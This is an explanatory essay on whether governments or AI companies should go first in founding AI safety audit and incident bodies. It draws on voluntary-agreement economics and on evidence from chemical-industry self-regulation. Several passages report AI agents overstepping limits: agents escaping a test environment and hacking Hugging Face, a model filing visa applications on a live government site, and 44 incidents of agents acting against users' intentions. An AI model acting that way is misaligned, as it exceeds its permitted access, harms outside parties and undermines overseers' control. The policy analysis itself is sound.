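# Who should go first in creating AI safety bodies, governments or companies?

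## What does it mean for the state or the industry to go first?

AI safety bodies are organisations outside any one company that check how developers of advanced AI handle its dangers. An evaluation body tests AI models or audits the safety practices of the companies that build them. An incident body collects, investigates or shares reports of failures and near misses, such as an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers on its own) breaking out of a test environment. Governments have founded evaluation bodies since 2023, and in 2026 three of the largest AI companies were planning a standards body of their own. The dispute over who should start such a body, and who should get involved later, is about whether companies will keep cooperating once public pressure has passed and whether they will accept a body that can give them orders.

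Suppose a government wants one shared safety body for the whole industry, but the frontier developers (the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability) have not agreed to it. These companies have almost everything the body would work on: the models, the internal records and the staff who know what happened. The government can create the body anyway and write its powers into law, open an office without powers and invite the companies to take part, or wait for the companies to build a body and then give it legal force.

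In October 2026 the federal government was mixing these approaches. Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House's new AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force put an under secretary of war in charge of designing the process. One day later, three federal agencies published voluntary incident practices for companies.

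### What the bodies need from companies

Anyone can test a model through the interface that customers use, but such a test shows little. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort audits into four levels by how much the auditor sees. The lightest audit typically lasts a few weeks. The auditor can try several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch off some safety filters, but takes the company's own statements largely on trust. An audit at the next level lasts months. The company opens its training and testing logs and its records of computing use, release decisions and past incidents, and lets the auditor interview staff. The two highest levels add access to the inside of every model and a right to examine any decision. Brundage and colleagues thought these levels infeasible in January 2026. They put the cost, very roughly, at $300,000 to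 $600,000 for the lightest audit and several million dollars a year for the deepest. Auditors also need enough computing power to run their tests.

Each step up replaces trust with evidence, and each requires either the company's consent or a legal right to access. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, evaluators depended on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

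An incident body depends even more on candour, because outsiders often do not know that there is anything to ask about. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the evidence that investigators need, both technical (logs of what users asked, what the agent did and how its permissions changed) and organisational (such as approvals, documented safeguards and design changes after release). Automatic monitoring misses a good deal. In an analysis of generative AI cloud services that the paper cites, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

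A legal duty to report covers only the incidents that the law defines, and companies can choose whether to report the rest. The European Union's AI Act covers serious harm that has already happened, but not near misses. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers loss of control over a model only where it causes death or bodily injury, though it also covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

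Companies have reasons not to report incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites uncertainty about liability, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the fear of exposing intellectual property. EU aviation law addresses such fears by combining the duty to report with non-punitive treatment and the removal of identifying details.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in gives an idea of how much access an investigator can get without legal powers. OpenAI let in three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, on terms it set. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that the inquiry covered only the week of the attack, although the agents had been hacking for two months, and that the researchers got a few days in the company's offices. METR still produced 91 pages, the fullest account of the affair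 at the time, so access by consent was useful. But that access fell short of what METR wants for such inquiries, which includes the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Four meanings of "first", and five paths

"Going first" combines four separate questions. Who founds the body, by deciding to create it and writing its charter? Who pays for it? Who controls it, by choosing its board and approving its rules? And when do its decisions become legally binding on companies?

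The side that founds, funds or runs an oversight body does not always hold the final authority. American brokers pay for the private body that polices them, but a government agency can overrule it. A government can found, fund and run a testing institute that still has no power to make a company hand over a model.

The options differ mainly in who founds the body and when it gains legal force. A body is state-first if a government founds it, or fixes its powers, before the companies concerned have agreed. It is industry-first if companies found and run it before any law gives it powers. In a joint founding, the two sides agree on the design before the body opens. Dividing these three types further by when the body gains legal force gives five paths.

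| Path | Who founds | Who usually pays | Who controls | When decisions bind by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-first, compulsory | Government | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy | Government | From the start |
| State-first, voluntary | Government | Taxpayers | Government | Not at all; companies may decline |
| Industry-first, no handover planned | Companies | Companies | Companies, or a board they choose | Not at all, beyond any contract |
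| Industry-first, planned handover | Companies | Companies | Companies at first, later with a government agency above them | After a voluntary period |
| Joint founding | Both | Either or both | Shared | As agreed before opening |

Australia has chosen to have the state go first, with compulsory rules. In November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate for a new regulator, independent evaluation of frontier models, rapid incident reports and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there was no draft law yet, and that the government had not said which companies the law would cover. In the US Senate, Ed Markey has proposed a compulsory incident body, a five-member federal board that could subpoena witnesses, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

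The British, American and Japanese AI safety institutes of 2023 and 2024 began on the state-first, voluntary path. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as technical government bodies with no regulatory powers. It also records the worry that their closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

The clearest example of an industry-first scheme with a planned handover is the proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them to enter the US market. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* contrasts this with the position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted a federal agency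 with statutory power to block unsafe models. Hassabis's scheme is also close to joint founding, since he wanted Washington's backing from the start. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning by September had no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Joint founding was also an option. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, says the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further. A body can therefore change paths before it opens, and also afterwards, because a legislature may give an industry body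 powers its founders never asked for.

### Private bodies with public powers

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. A supervised SRO works under a government agency, its supervisor, that approves its rules and can overrule it. For American brokers, the SRO is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) and the supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how the two work together. Every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, and industry fees pay for it. A major rule change goes through public comment and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend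 or permanently bar them. Members can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Delegated powers are legal powers of the state, such as making binding rules or imposing fines, that a body outside the government exercises. An ordinary trade association has no such powers, so it can expel a member but cannot shut down a company that never joined. In the United States, the constitutional doctrine of private nondelegation bars the government from giving these powers to a private body without keeping control over their use. Thomas, who proposes a self-regulatory organization for AI, therefore gives its government supervisor the final say over rules and penalties.

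A company's consent to delegated powers differs from its duty to obey them. The duty comes from statute and binds companies that lobbied against the law as much as those that asked for it. A company consents when it accepts the body's right to give it orders and does not try to get those orders narrowed or repealed. Under Hassabis's plan, companies would consent before they had a duty to obey, while under Australia's the duty will apply whether or not they ever consent.

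Companies' willingness to cooperate matters even where the law compels disclosure, because a statute can obtain documents far more easily than it can get an engineer to mention a near miss that no legal definition covers. An Australian parliamentary committee seems to have recognised this. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee recommended giving evaluators "employee-like access" inside the companies, but also barring regulators from penalising companies on the basis of certain information they must report.

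### Why a signature is weak evidence

Buy-in means that a company cooperates in practice by joining the body, giving it access, helping to fund it, complying even when that is burdensome, and staying when the pressure fades. A company can sign a declaration about as easily whether or not it intends to do these things, so its signature is little evidence of its intentions.

In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures that had no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). In November, ten companies and six governments signed the Paris Call, which promises some independent testing. Google and Meta did not sign, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international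 declaration on AI safety and security*.

Companies can abandon even sincere safety promises. Thomas recounts that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new model releases, arguing that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI cut the time it spent on safety tests before release. Thomas blames competition, and if that is right, a company's good intentions when a body is founded are a poor guide to its behaviour two years later.

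The access that companies give outside evaluators is better evidence that they will make real concessions. For a METR report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and much non-public information. The report documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. Providing this access was a real concession, but a single exercise cannot show that the companies would do it again under less favorable conditions.

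### The case for each order

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early answer to this question, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called industry self-regulation an important first step but expected it to be insufficient. They thought voluntary standards and certification would build skills and organisations that formal regulation could use. For the next stage, they considered an authority that could demand information and impose fines, and perhaps licences for the riskiest models.

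In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aviation, medical software and nuclear cyber security, to work out who should test AI models. Public bodies did more of the work where potential harm to outsiders was severe, the risks uncertain, the information sensitive and the companies' claims expensive to check. For AI, they recommended that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests and that private auditors handle much of the rest under public oversight. The study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure how well each regime works.

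One argument for the state going first is its authority. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that, as far as Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI knew, the only outsiders to examine the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal investigator that can compel documents and testimony, as the National Transportation Safety Board can after a plane crash. Another argument is independence. An auditor with a stake in the company's goodwill tends to do worse work, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. A government body also has public legitimacy, because it answers to elected politicians for how much risk it lets other people bear.

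Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers are best placed to devise new safety practices and that regulators are short of expertise and information. Both assumptions support the industry going first, and Thomas bases his case for it on the same points. Much of what a regulator must know about a model is a trade secret or known only to the people who trained it, and government pay and hiring rules make those people hard to recruit. An industry-funded body can pay market wages, borrow staff from the companies and change a test far faster than a legislature can change a law.

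This is a strong argument for letting the industry write the rules, but a weaker one for letting it go first. Under Thomas's own proposal, Congress would first create the supervisor and require every frontier developer to join, and the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, would then become the SRO. Brundage and colleagues also want audits done mostly by private bodies under public oversight, an arrangement either side could start. The advantage of the industry starting alone is speed. Hassabis wanted his proposed body to be operating before the end of 2026, while Congress was moving slowly and the White House was not pressing for new AI rules.

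## Why would a company join a safety body before the law requires it?

Environmental economists have worked on this question since the 1990s, when governments began to sign agreements with polluters instead of passing laws. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, noted that such agreements had once been marginal outside a few countries such as Germany and Japan, but that by then governments almost everywhere used them. Most of the theory is therefore about pollution, but it carries over to AI fairly well because it assumes only a costly effort that the public wants and the company would rather avoid. One important difference is that regulators can usually measure emissions, while a safety body often has to rely on companies to report what happened.

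### Bargaining under the threat of a law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) gives the standard account. A regulator offers a company a voluntary agreement. If the company accepts, no law follows. If it refuses, the legislature may pass one. The threat of law, written p, is the probability that companies assign to a law passing if they refuse.

Each side compares the agreement with this gamble. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching slides on Charles Kolstad's environmental economics textbook, gives the two conditions for a deal:

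- The company accepts if the cost of the scheme ≤ p × the cost of the law.
- The regulator accepts if the net benefit of the scheme ≥ p × the net benefit of the law.

An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions work together. Suppose a law would cost a company 200 a year and bring society 500. The net benefit, which is society's gain minus the company's cost, is 300. A voluntary scheme with strictness s, which can be anything from 0 to 1, costs the company 150s and brings society 500s, a net benefit of 350s. At full strictness, the scheme costs less than the law because the company can choose its own methods.

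The company accepts a strictness s if 150s ≤ 200p, so the most it will accept is 1.33p. The government accepts if 350s ≥ 300p, so the least it will accept is 0.857p. If p is 0.6, they can agree on any strictness between 0.51 and 0.80.

Suppose they settle on 0.7. The scheme costs the company 105 a year, less than the 120 it expects the law to cost. If an election then lowers p to 0.2, the expected cost of the law falls to 40 and the company's limit falls to 0.27. The company would now save 65 a year by leaving, so the scheme lasts only if something else makes leaving cost at least that much.

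The government may also want to leave the agreement. At a strictness of 0.7, the scheme brings a net benefit of 245, but the government can expect a larger benefit from the law once p rises above about 0.82. The company wants to leave once p falls below about 0.53. A scheme of fixed strictness therefore survives only while the threat of a law stays between those two values. A serious accident could end the agreement by raising the threat above this range, as could a change of government that lowered it too far.

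In an earlier paper, the same economists, Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that with a single company there is always some agreement that benefits both sides. The threat of law determines how strict the agreement is, so a weak threat produces a weak scheme rather than none. In the illustration, the two sides can still agree at p = 0.2 on a strictness between 0.17 and 0.27. If AI works the same way, outsiders can learn very little from seeing that every large developer has joined a safety body until they know what the body asks of its members.

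The White House's demand that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree on standards was a threat of this kind, but a weak one as long as the White House was not pressing for new rules. By Segerson and Miceli's reasoning, that threat alone would support only a mild scheme, but the companies also faced state and foreign laws.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

The argument so far assumes that a company keeps its word once it has signed. Glachant drops this assumption because only a few voluntary agreements, in the Netherlands and Belgium, were legally binding. If a company breaks its promise, the regulator can only ask the legislature to pass the law after all. That takes time, and a cost in the future weighs less than a cost today.

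In the illustration, suppose a law is certain to follow a broken promise, but only after several years. The law would cost the company 200, but because of the delay the company treats this as 100. Keeping the promise costs 105, so the company does better to sign, break its promise and accept the law when it comes. Glachant calls this a delaying strategy. Lobbying against the law would also cost money, which gives the company some reason to comply. But in the fuller version of Glachant's model, only the company knows how heavily it discounts the future, so the regulator cannot tell a company that intends to keep its promise from one that only wants to delay the law.

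This seems a serious worry for AI. A frontier developer that expects the next two years to decide its place in the market has good reason to give much less weight to later losses. It may therefore gain more from a voluntary body that delays legislation for those two years than it would later lose under the law.

Lobbying affects the case for voluntary agreements in two opposite ways. A legislature that gives in to lobbyists will pass a weaker law, which makes a voluntary agreement look better by comparison. But the law is also the punishment for breaking the agreement, so weakening it makes a company's promise to comply less credible. Glachant concludes that governments should use such agreements very selectively.

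### Moving first to weaken the threat

Segerson and Miceli assume the threat of law already exists. In practice, someone has to create it by gathering evidence and persuading legislators, and a company can make that work seem less worthwhile by acting before anyone asks. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models this possibility in three stages. First, the company acts on its own. The regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement. If the talks fail, the regulator goes to the legislature, and the more effort it makes there, the more likely a law becomes.

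The company's early effort reduces what a law could still add. In the numbers used above, a company that starts alone at a strictness of 0.3 already provides a net benefit of 105, so a law would add 195 instead of 300. Because the regulator has less to gain, it makes less effort, and the threat of a law is weaker. The company can then negotiate a less strict standard.

Fleckinger and Glachant find that this early self-regulation leaves society worse off if an agreement follows, but better off if the regulator's only alternative is a law. Self-regulation makes no difference to welfare if the regulator can change only the strictness of the law and not its probability. A related model by Lyon and Maxwell, in which the government attempts a law before it offers an agreement and pays companies to take part, gives the opposite result to Fleckinger and Glachant's.

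These findings suggest that an industry-first body can weaken support for the law that is supposed to empower it later. If the handover needs a fresh vote, regulators have to win it after companies have dealt with the most visible part of the problem. Writing the handover into law before the body opens would avoid this, but then companies would not really be going first.

Fleckinger and Glachant also argue against legislating first and negotiating afterwards, because a company has no reason to enter an agreement once the threatened law has passed. This is a fair point against a government that passes its strictest law at once and then hopes companies will voluntarily do more. It does not apply when a government starts with a body that has no powers, such as the early AI safety institutes, because the legislature can still act if companies refuse to cooperate.

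A company may want to discourage consumers as well as regulators. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model consumers who must bear a cost to organise before they can push for regulation. Companies can restrain themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worth that cost. This resembles keeping a rival out of a market, except that a company usually deters a rival by making entry less profitable, whereas self-restraint deters consumers by making them better off.

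The three economists tested this on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that the threat of regulation was rising, and found that companies released less where membership grew. This supports the theory, but membership is an imperfect measure of the threat. People who join conservation groups are also customers, employees and neighbours, and a company might respond to them even if it expected no new law.

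For AI, the theory suggests that companies will do most about the harms that campaigners can see and explain, such as a chatbot harming a child. A near miss inside a test environment usually can't prompt a campaign, because nobody outside the company knows about it. A body built to prevent campaigns could therefore be quite active and still neglect the cases that an incident body most needs.

### Evidence from Europe

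In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) asked whether industries regulate themselves only in a "shadow of hierarchy", meaning that a government stands ready to intervene. They studied voluntary commitments by Europe's plastics industry on PVC and its paper industry on recycling, and found that the threat of legislation made the companies willing to regulate themselves.

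We can't judge how often such threats fail from two industries that reached an agreement. Niclas Meyer describes a failure in intermodal transport, which moves freight in one container by ship, rail and road. The European Commission's threat to legislate appeared very credible, and the EU institutions had a good deal of control over the private process. These were the conditions that earlier research had treated as necessary for a threat to work, but this one did not have the predicted effect.

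A credible threat may therefore be needed, but it is not enough. Segerson (2018), a later review of this research, cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches are most likely to work when a strong regulatory threat accompanies them. The case of intermodal transport suggests that the simple theory is incomplete, because a threat gives an industry a reason to want an agreement, but the companies still have to agree among themselves. Researchers have separately measured whether such schemes change what companies do.

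### Several companies, one scheme

A voluntary scheme that prevents a law spares every company from it, including those that never joined. Suppose five companies take part in the scheme from the illustration, each paying 105. If one leaves and the scheme survives, the chance of a law might rise from zero to 0.1. The company that left would save 105 and add only 20 to its expected costs, so it would be better off leaving. If its departure would end the scheme and return the chance of a law to 0.6, leaving would carry an expected cost of 120, more than the 105 it pays to stay. Companies therefore have the most reason to cooperate when the scheme would collapse without them.

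*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that must meet a joint emissions target or face a tax. Each company would prefer that the others cut emissions, but a subgroup still has an incentive to take part. Free riding therefore makes a voluntary scheme harder to achieve, but not impossible. There are so few frontier AI developers that each one is probably hard for a safety body to do without.

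However, a partial scheme is much less useful for AI safety than for pollution. If half the factories cut their emissions twice as far, the industry can still meet its target, but testing one developer's models twice as thoroughly doesn't make another developer's untested models any safer. Members are also at a competitive disadvantage to companies that stay out, which was much of Anthropic's reason for dropping its guarantee about new releases.

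Companies that stay in the negotiations can weaken the outcome too. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, found a "toughest firm principle": when several companies negotiate with a regulator, the one that most aggressively resists environmental control essentially determines the outcome. Opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia may have had a similar effect on the White House's plan for a public-private regulator. A body founded by the three most willing companies avoids this problem at first, but will face it when it tries to bring in the rest.

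Companies in one industry may also share a reputation. If customers and voters cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, an accident at either hurts both. The careful company then has a reason to want its competitors inspected, even if no law requires it. American nuclear operators founded their own safety institute after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, partly because they believed another accident at any plant would threaten them all.

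A shared reputation does not guarantee a strict safety body. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that some voluntary pollution programmes come from an industry's effort to improve its image, and a weak body can do this as long as the public cannot judge its work. According to the SRCC slides, the best performers are also the most likely to join voluntary programmes, so membership may change little while the worst performers stay outside.

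### Benefits for members, and a hand in the rules

A safety body can reduce free riding by offering benefits that only members receive. Delmas and Keller (2005) take this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that some companies will help provide a public good whatever the others do, if they gain enough from it themselves. Members-only benefits matter because most voluntary environmental programmes have no explicit sanctions for free riders.

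Governments can offer members lighter treatment. Under its Performance Track programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency let participants report less often and gave them more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits (Innes and Sam 2008). But under an earlier programme, which asked companies to cut toxic releases, the agency promised that members would still face normal enforcement and that companies that declined to join would not face extra scrutiny. Mexico went further. Companies there with a "clean" certificate could effectively delay inspections and possible fines, according to Vidovic and Khanna.

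Such favours help recruitment, but they can undermine a safety body. A company that joins to get fewer inspections wants less oversight, and may stop cooperating if it doesn't get it. Benefits that come from the body's own work look safer. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) mentions technical help, shared information and innovation among members, and a better reputation that can raise demand. An AI body might give its members test methods or warnings about new attacks, which a company would lose if it left.

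Some companies join to influence later rules. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* discusses the aluminium producer Alcoa, which could benefit from its early emission cuts if a later permit system gave credit for past progress. Innes and Sam describe a case in which a company helps bring about tighter standards because they will cost its rivals more. In AI, a legislature may later adopt the first tests that developers write, with thresholds and methods that suit the companies already using them.

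With these motives included, the company's condition from the first illustration becomes longer. It stays as long as:

cost of the scheme ≤ p × cost of the law + value of member benefits + cost of leaving

A company in a scheme of strictness 0.7 would stay at p = 0.2 if the last two terms added up to at least 65. Those terms could include useful information, a contractual penalty, or the loss of customers and insurers who require membership.

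### What happens when politics changes

Companies can have good reasons to cooperate before a law exists, according to all the accounts. The accounts differ on what determines how long the cooperation lasts.

| Reason to cooperate | If a government or majority opposed to regulation takes over | If public attention changes |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a law (Segerson and Miceli) | Companies leave, or ask for a weaker scheme, once it costs more than the expected law | No effect unless it changes the chance of a law; a sharp rise may lead the government to prefer legislation |
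| Forestalling a campaign (Maxwell and colleagues) | Companies do less, because a campaign is less likely to succeed | Companies do more when campaigners can organise easily, and less when interest fades |
| A standing threat to intervene (Héritier and Eckert) | Willingness falls if the threat loses credibility, and may return with a new proposal | Little effect while officials keep the threat credible |
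| Shared reputation | Little direct effect | Companies cooperate more after an accident and less as people forget it |
| Benefits for members | Government favours may end; benefits from the body itself continue | Little effect, apart from the value of a good name |
| Influence over later rules | Weaker, if companies no longer expect rules | Stronger when attention makes rules likely |

The predictions for motives other than a legislative threat follow from the logic of each motive, and nobody in this literature has tested them on AI companies. They can still help a founder design a safety body. Most of the reasons in the table shift with elections and news cycles, but a founder can influence how useful the body's services are and how much members lose by leaving, whether governments or companies go first. A government could make membership a condition of selling to public agencies, while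 companies could sign contracts with each other that penalize withdrawal. But companies have to accept those contracts while the threat of legislation is still high, since they would have little reason to do so afterwards.

Two of the motives also lead companies to opposite views of delegated powers. A company that joined to prevent a law will resist giving the body legal force, because binding rules are what it joined to avoid. A company that joined to shape the law may welcome legal force, especially if it would bind competitors to tests the company already passes. While the body is voluntary, both companies can attend its meetings, hand over their models and pay their fees, so the difference may show only when a legislature takes up a bill to make the body's decisions binding.

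## Do industry bodies change conduct, and do they hold back legislation?

An industry body can affect safety by changing what its members do and by making a law more or less likely. These effects need separate evidence, because a body that achieves nothing may weaken support for a law as much as one that prevents accidents. The best evidence on conduct comes from the American chemical industry, whose main trade association has run a safety programme called Responsible Care since the late 1980s. Outsiders can use a public register of toxic releases to check how the association's members perform.

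### A safety programme without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association started Responsible Care after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that people living more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between companies.

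Every member of the association had to adopt the programme. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices for areas such as emergency response, process safety and pollution prevention. A company had to have a plan for cutting waste, for example, but could decide how much. Each year it graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

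King and Lenox wanted to know whether such a programme could work through softer means, such as embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new norms and shared know-how. They used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's releases with their estimate of what was normal for its size and line of business.

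Companies whose plants were dirtier than expected were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the usual variation in a company's yearly results, and it was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test has little power because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore warn against concluding that the programme did harm, but they are more confident that it did not help.

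The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. The reductions sped up after 1990, but almost entirely among companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies that had not joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully from the start and so looked dirtier than they were.

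Comparing members with non-members will also make the programme look worse than it is if the companies that join are those that find it hardest to cut pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, corrected for this by predicting membership from facts that should not directly affect the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make membership worthwhile for Dow. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then enter the programme too, although nothing about Louisiana had changed, so any later change there would be easier to attribute to the programme.

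Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar non-member plants. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by 4% a year, so the increase equals about four years of lost progress. However, an earlier draft of the study, with a somewhat smaller sample, found no significant average effect on pollution per employee. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution, but the finding that it increased pollution seems to depend more on the sample and method. If membership did increase pollution, the reason may be that regulators watched members less closely, or that companies felt free to relax after advertising their good behaviour.

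### Why accidents were different

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and finds that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched member plants with similar non-member plants, put the reduction at only 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

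The chemical industry's programme seems to have prevented accidents without reducing pollution, although its codes covered both and carried no penalties for either. The most likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm neighbours. Managers may also have taken the safety codes more seriously because the Bhopal disaster prompted the programme.

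If this explanation is right, a voluntary AI body would be most effective against failures that hurt the developer itself, such as the theft of a model or an agent that damages the company's own systems. It would do less to prevent harm to outsiders, such as fraud that customers commit with the model. It could still help prevent accidents that embarrass the whole industry, which is a large part of what governments want from it.

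### What outside certification added

The association tightened the programme after 2002, as Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. Independent, accredited firms began to audit members' headquarters and plants in 2005. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

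Critics of the early programme had asked for this change, but researchers found it had little effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied a similar method to 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

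The audits may have failed because they confirmed that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, without requiring any particular level of emissions. An AI auditor can likewise confirm that a developer has written a safety framework and followed its procedures without learning whether the model is dangerous.

Certification does sometimes work. The draft by Vidovic and colleagues cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Responsible Care modelled its own certificate on that standard, so it is hard to explain why the results differed. By the time Responsible Care's audits began, the law already required much of what the programme did, so the audits may have had less to improve.

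### When companies keep their promises

Government inspections seem to matter more than certificates. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act kept their commitments to regulate themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

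*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, by the same two researchers (Toffel and Short), found that facilities that promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only for those with clean records. It also found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that made the promise. This is a sensible reward for companies that keep their word, but for the rest it reduces the scrutiny that makes promises credible.

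The finding about threats conflicts somewhat with the bargaining model, in which the threat of a law leads companies to negotiate, but the two can be reconciled. Short and Toffel studied threats of sanctions under an existing law, while the model concerns a law that might pass. A threat may also be more effective at getting a company to sign an agreement than at getting it to do the work afterwards. Regulators presumably threaten the companies they trust least, so some of the difference may come from the companies rather than the threats.

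In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky summarizes the research as showing that regulators' "watchful eyes" do more than their "shaking fists" to make companies keep such promises. Short adds that activists can do some of the watching. This is only partly true for AI, because activists can see a polluted river but not a developer's internal test logs. An industry body that opens before any agency can inspect developers would lack the monitoring by regulators that mattered most in these studies. A government that went first with inspection powers, and used them regularly without threatening individual companies, would come closer to providing it.

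### Do voluntary steps reduce support for a law?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can use modest self-restraint to head off stricter rules. They ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental regulation. They gave each group information about voluntary environmental programmes and measured how it changed the group's demand for regulation.

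Malhotra and colleagues reported in the 2017 working paper that fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, but only when nearly all the companies in an industry had joined. The result for activists and officials is surprising because one would expect them to be harder to reassure than ordinary voters. In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra says the programmes signal that companies are already trying to solve the problem and that burdensome regulation is unnecessary.

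The experiments measured what people thought after reading about a programme. In real politics, campaigners would dispute the companies' account, and an accident could quickly discredit it. A voluntary programme might also increase support for a law by alerting people to a problem they had not noticed. The experiments show that a voluntary programme can reduce demand for public regulation (an effect called crowding out), even among people who know the subject, but they do not show how often this stops a bill.

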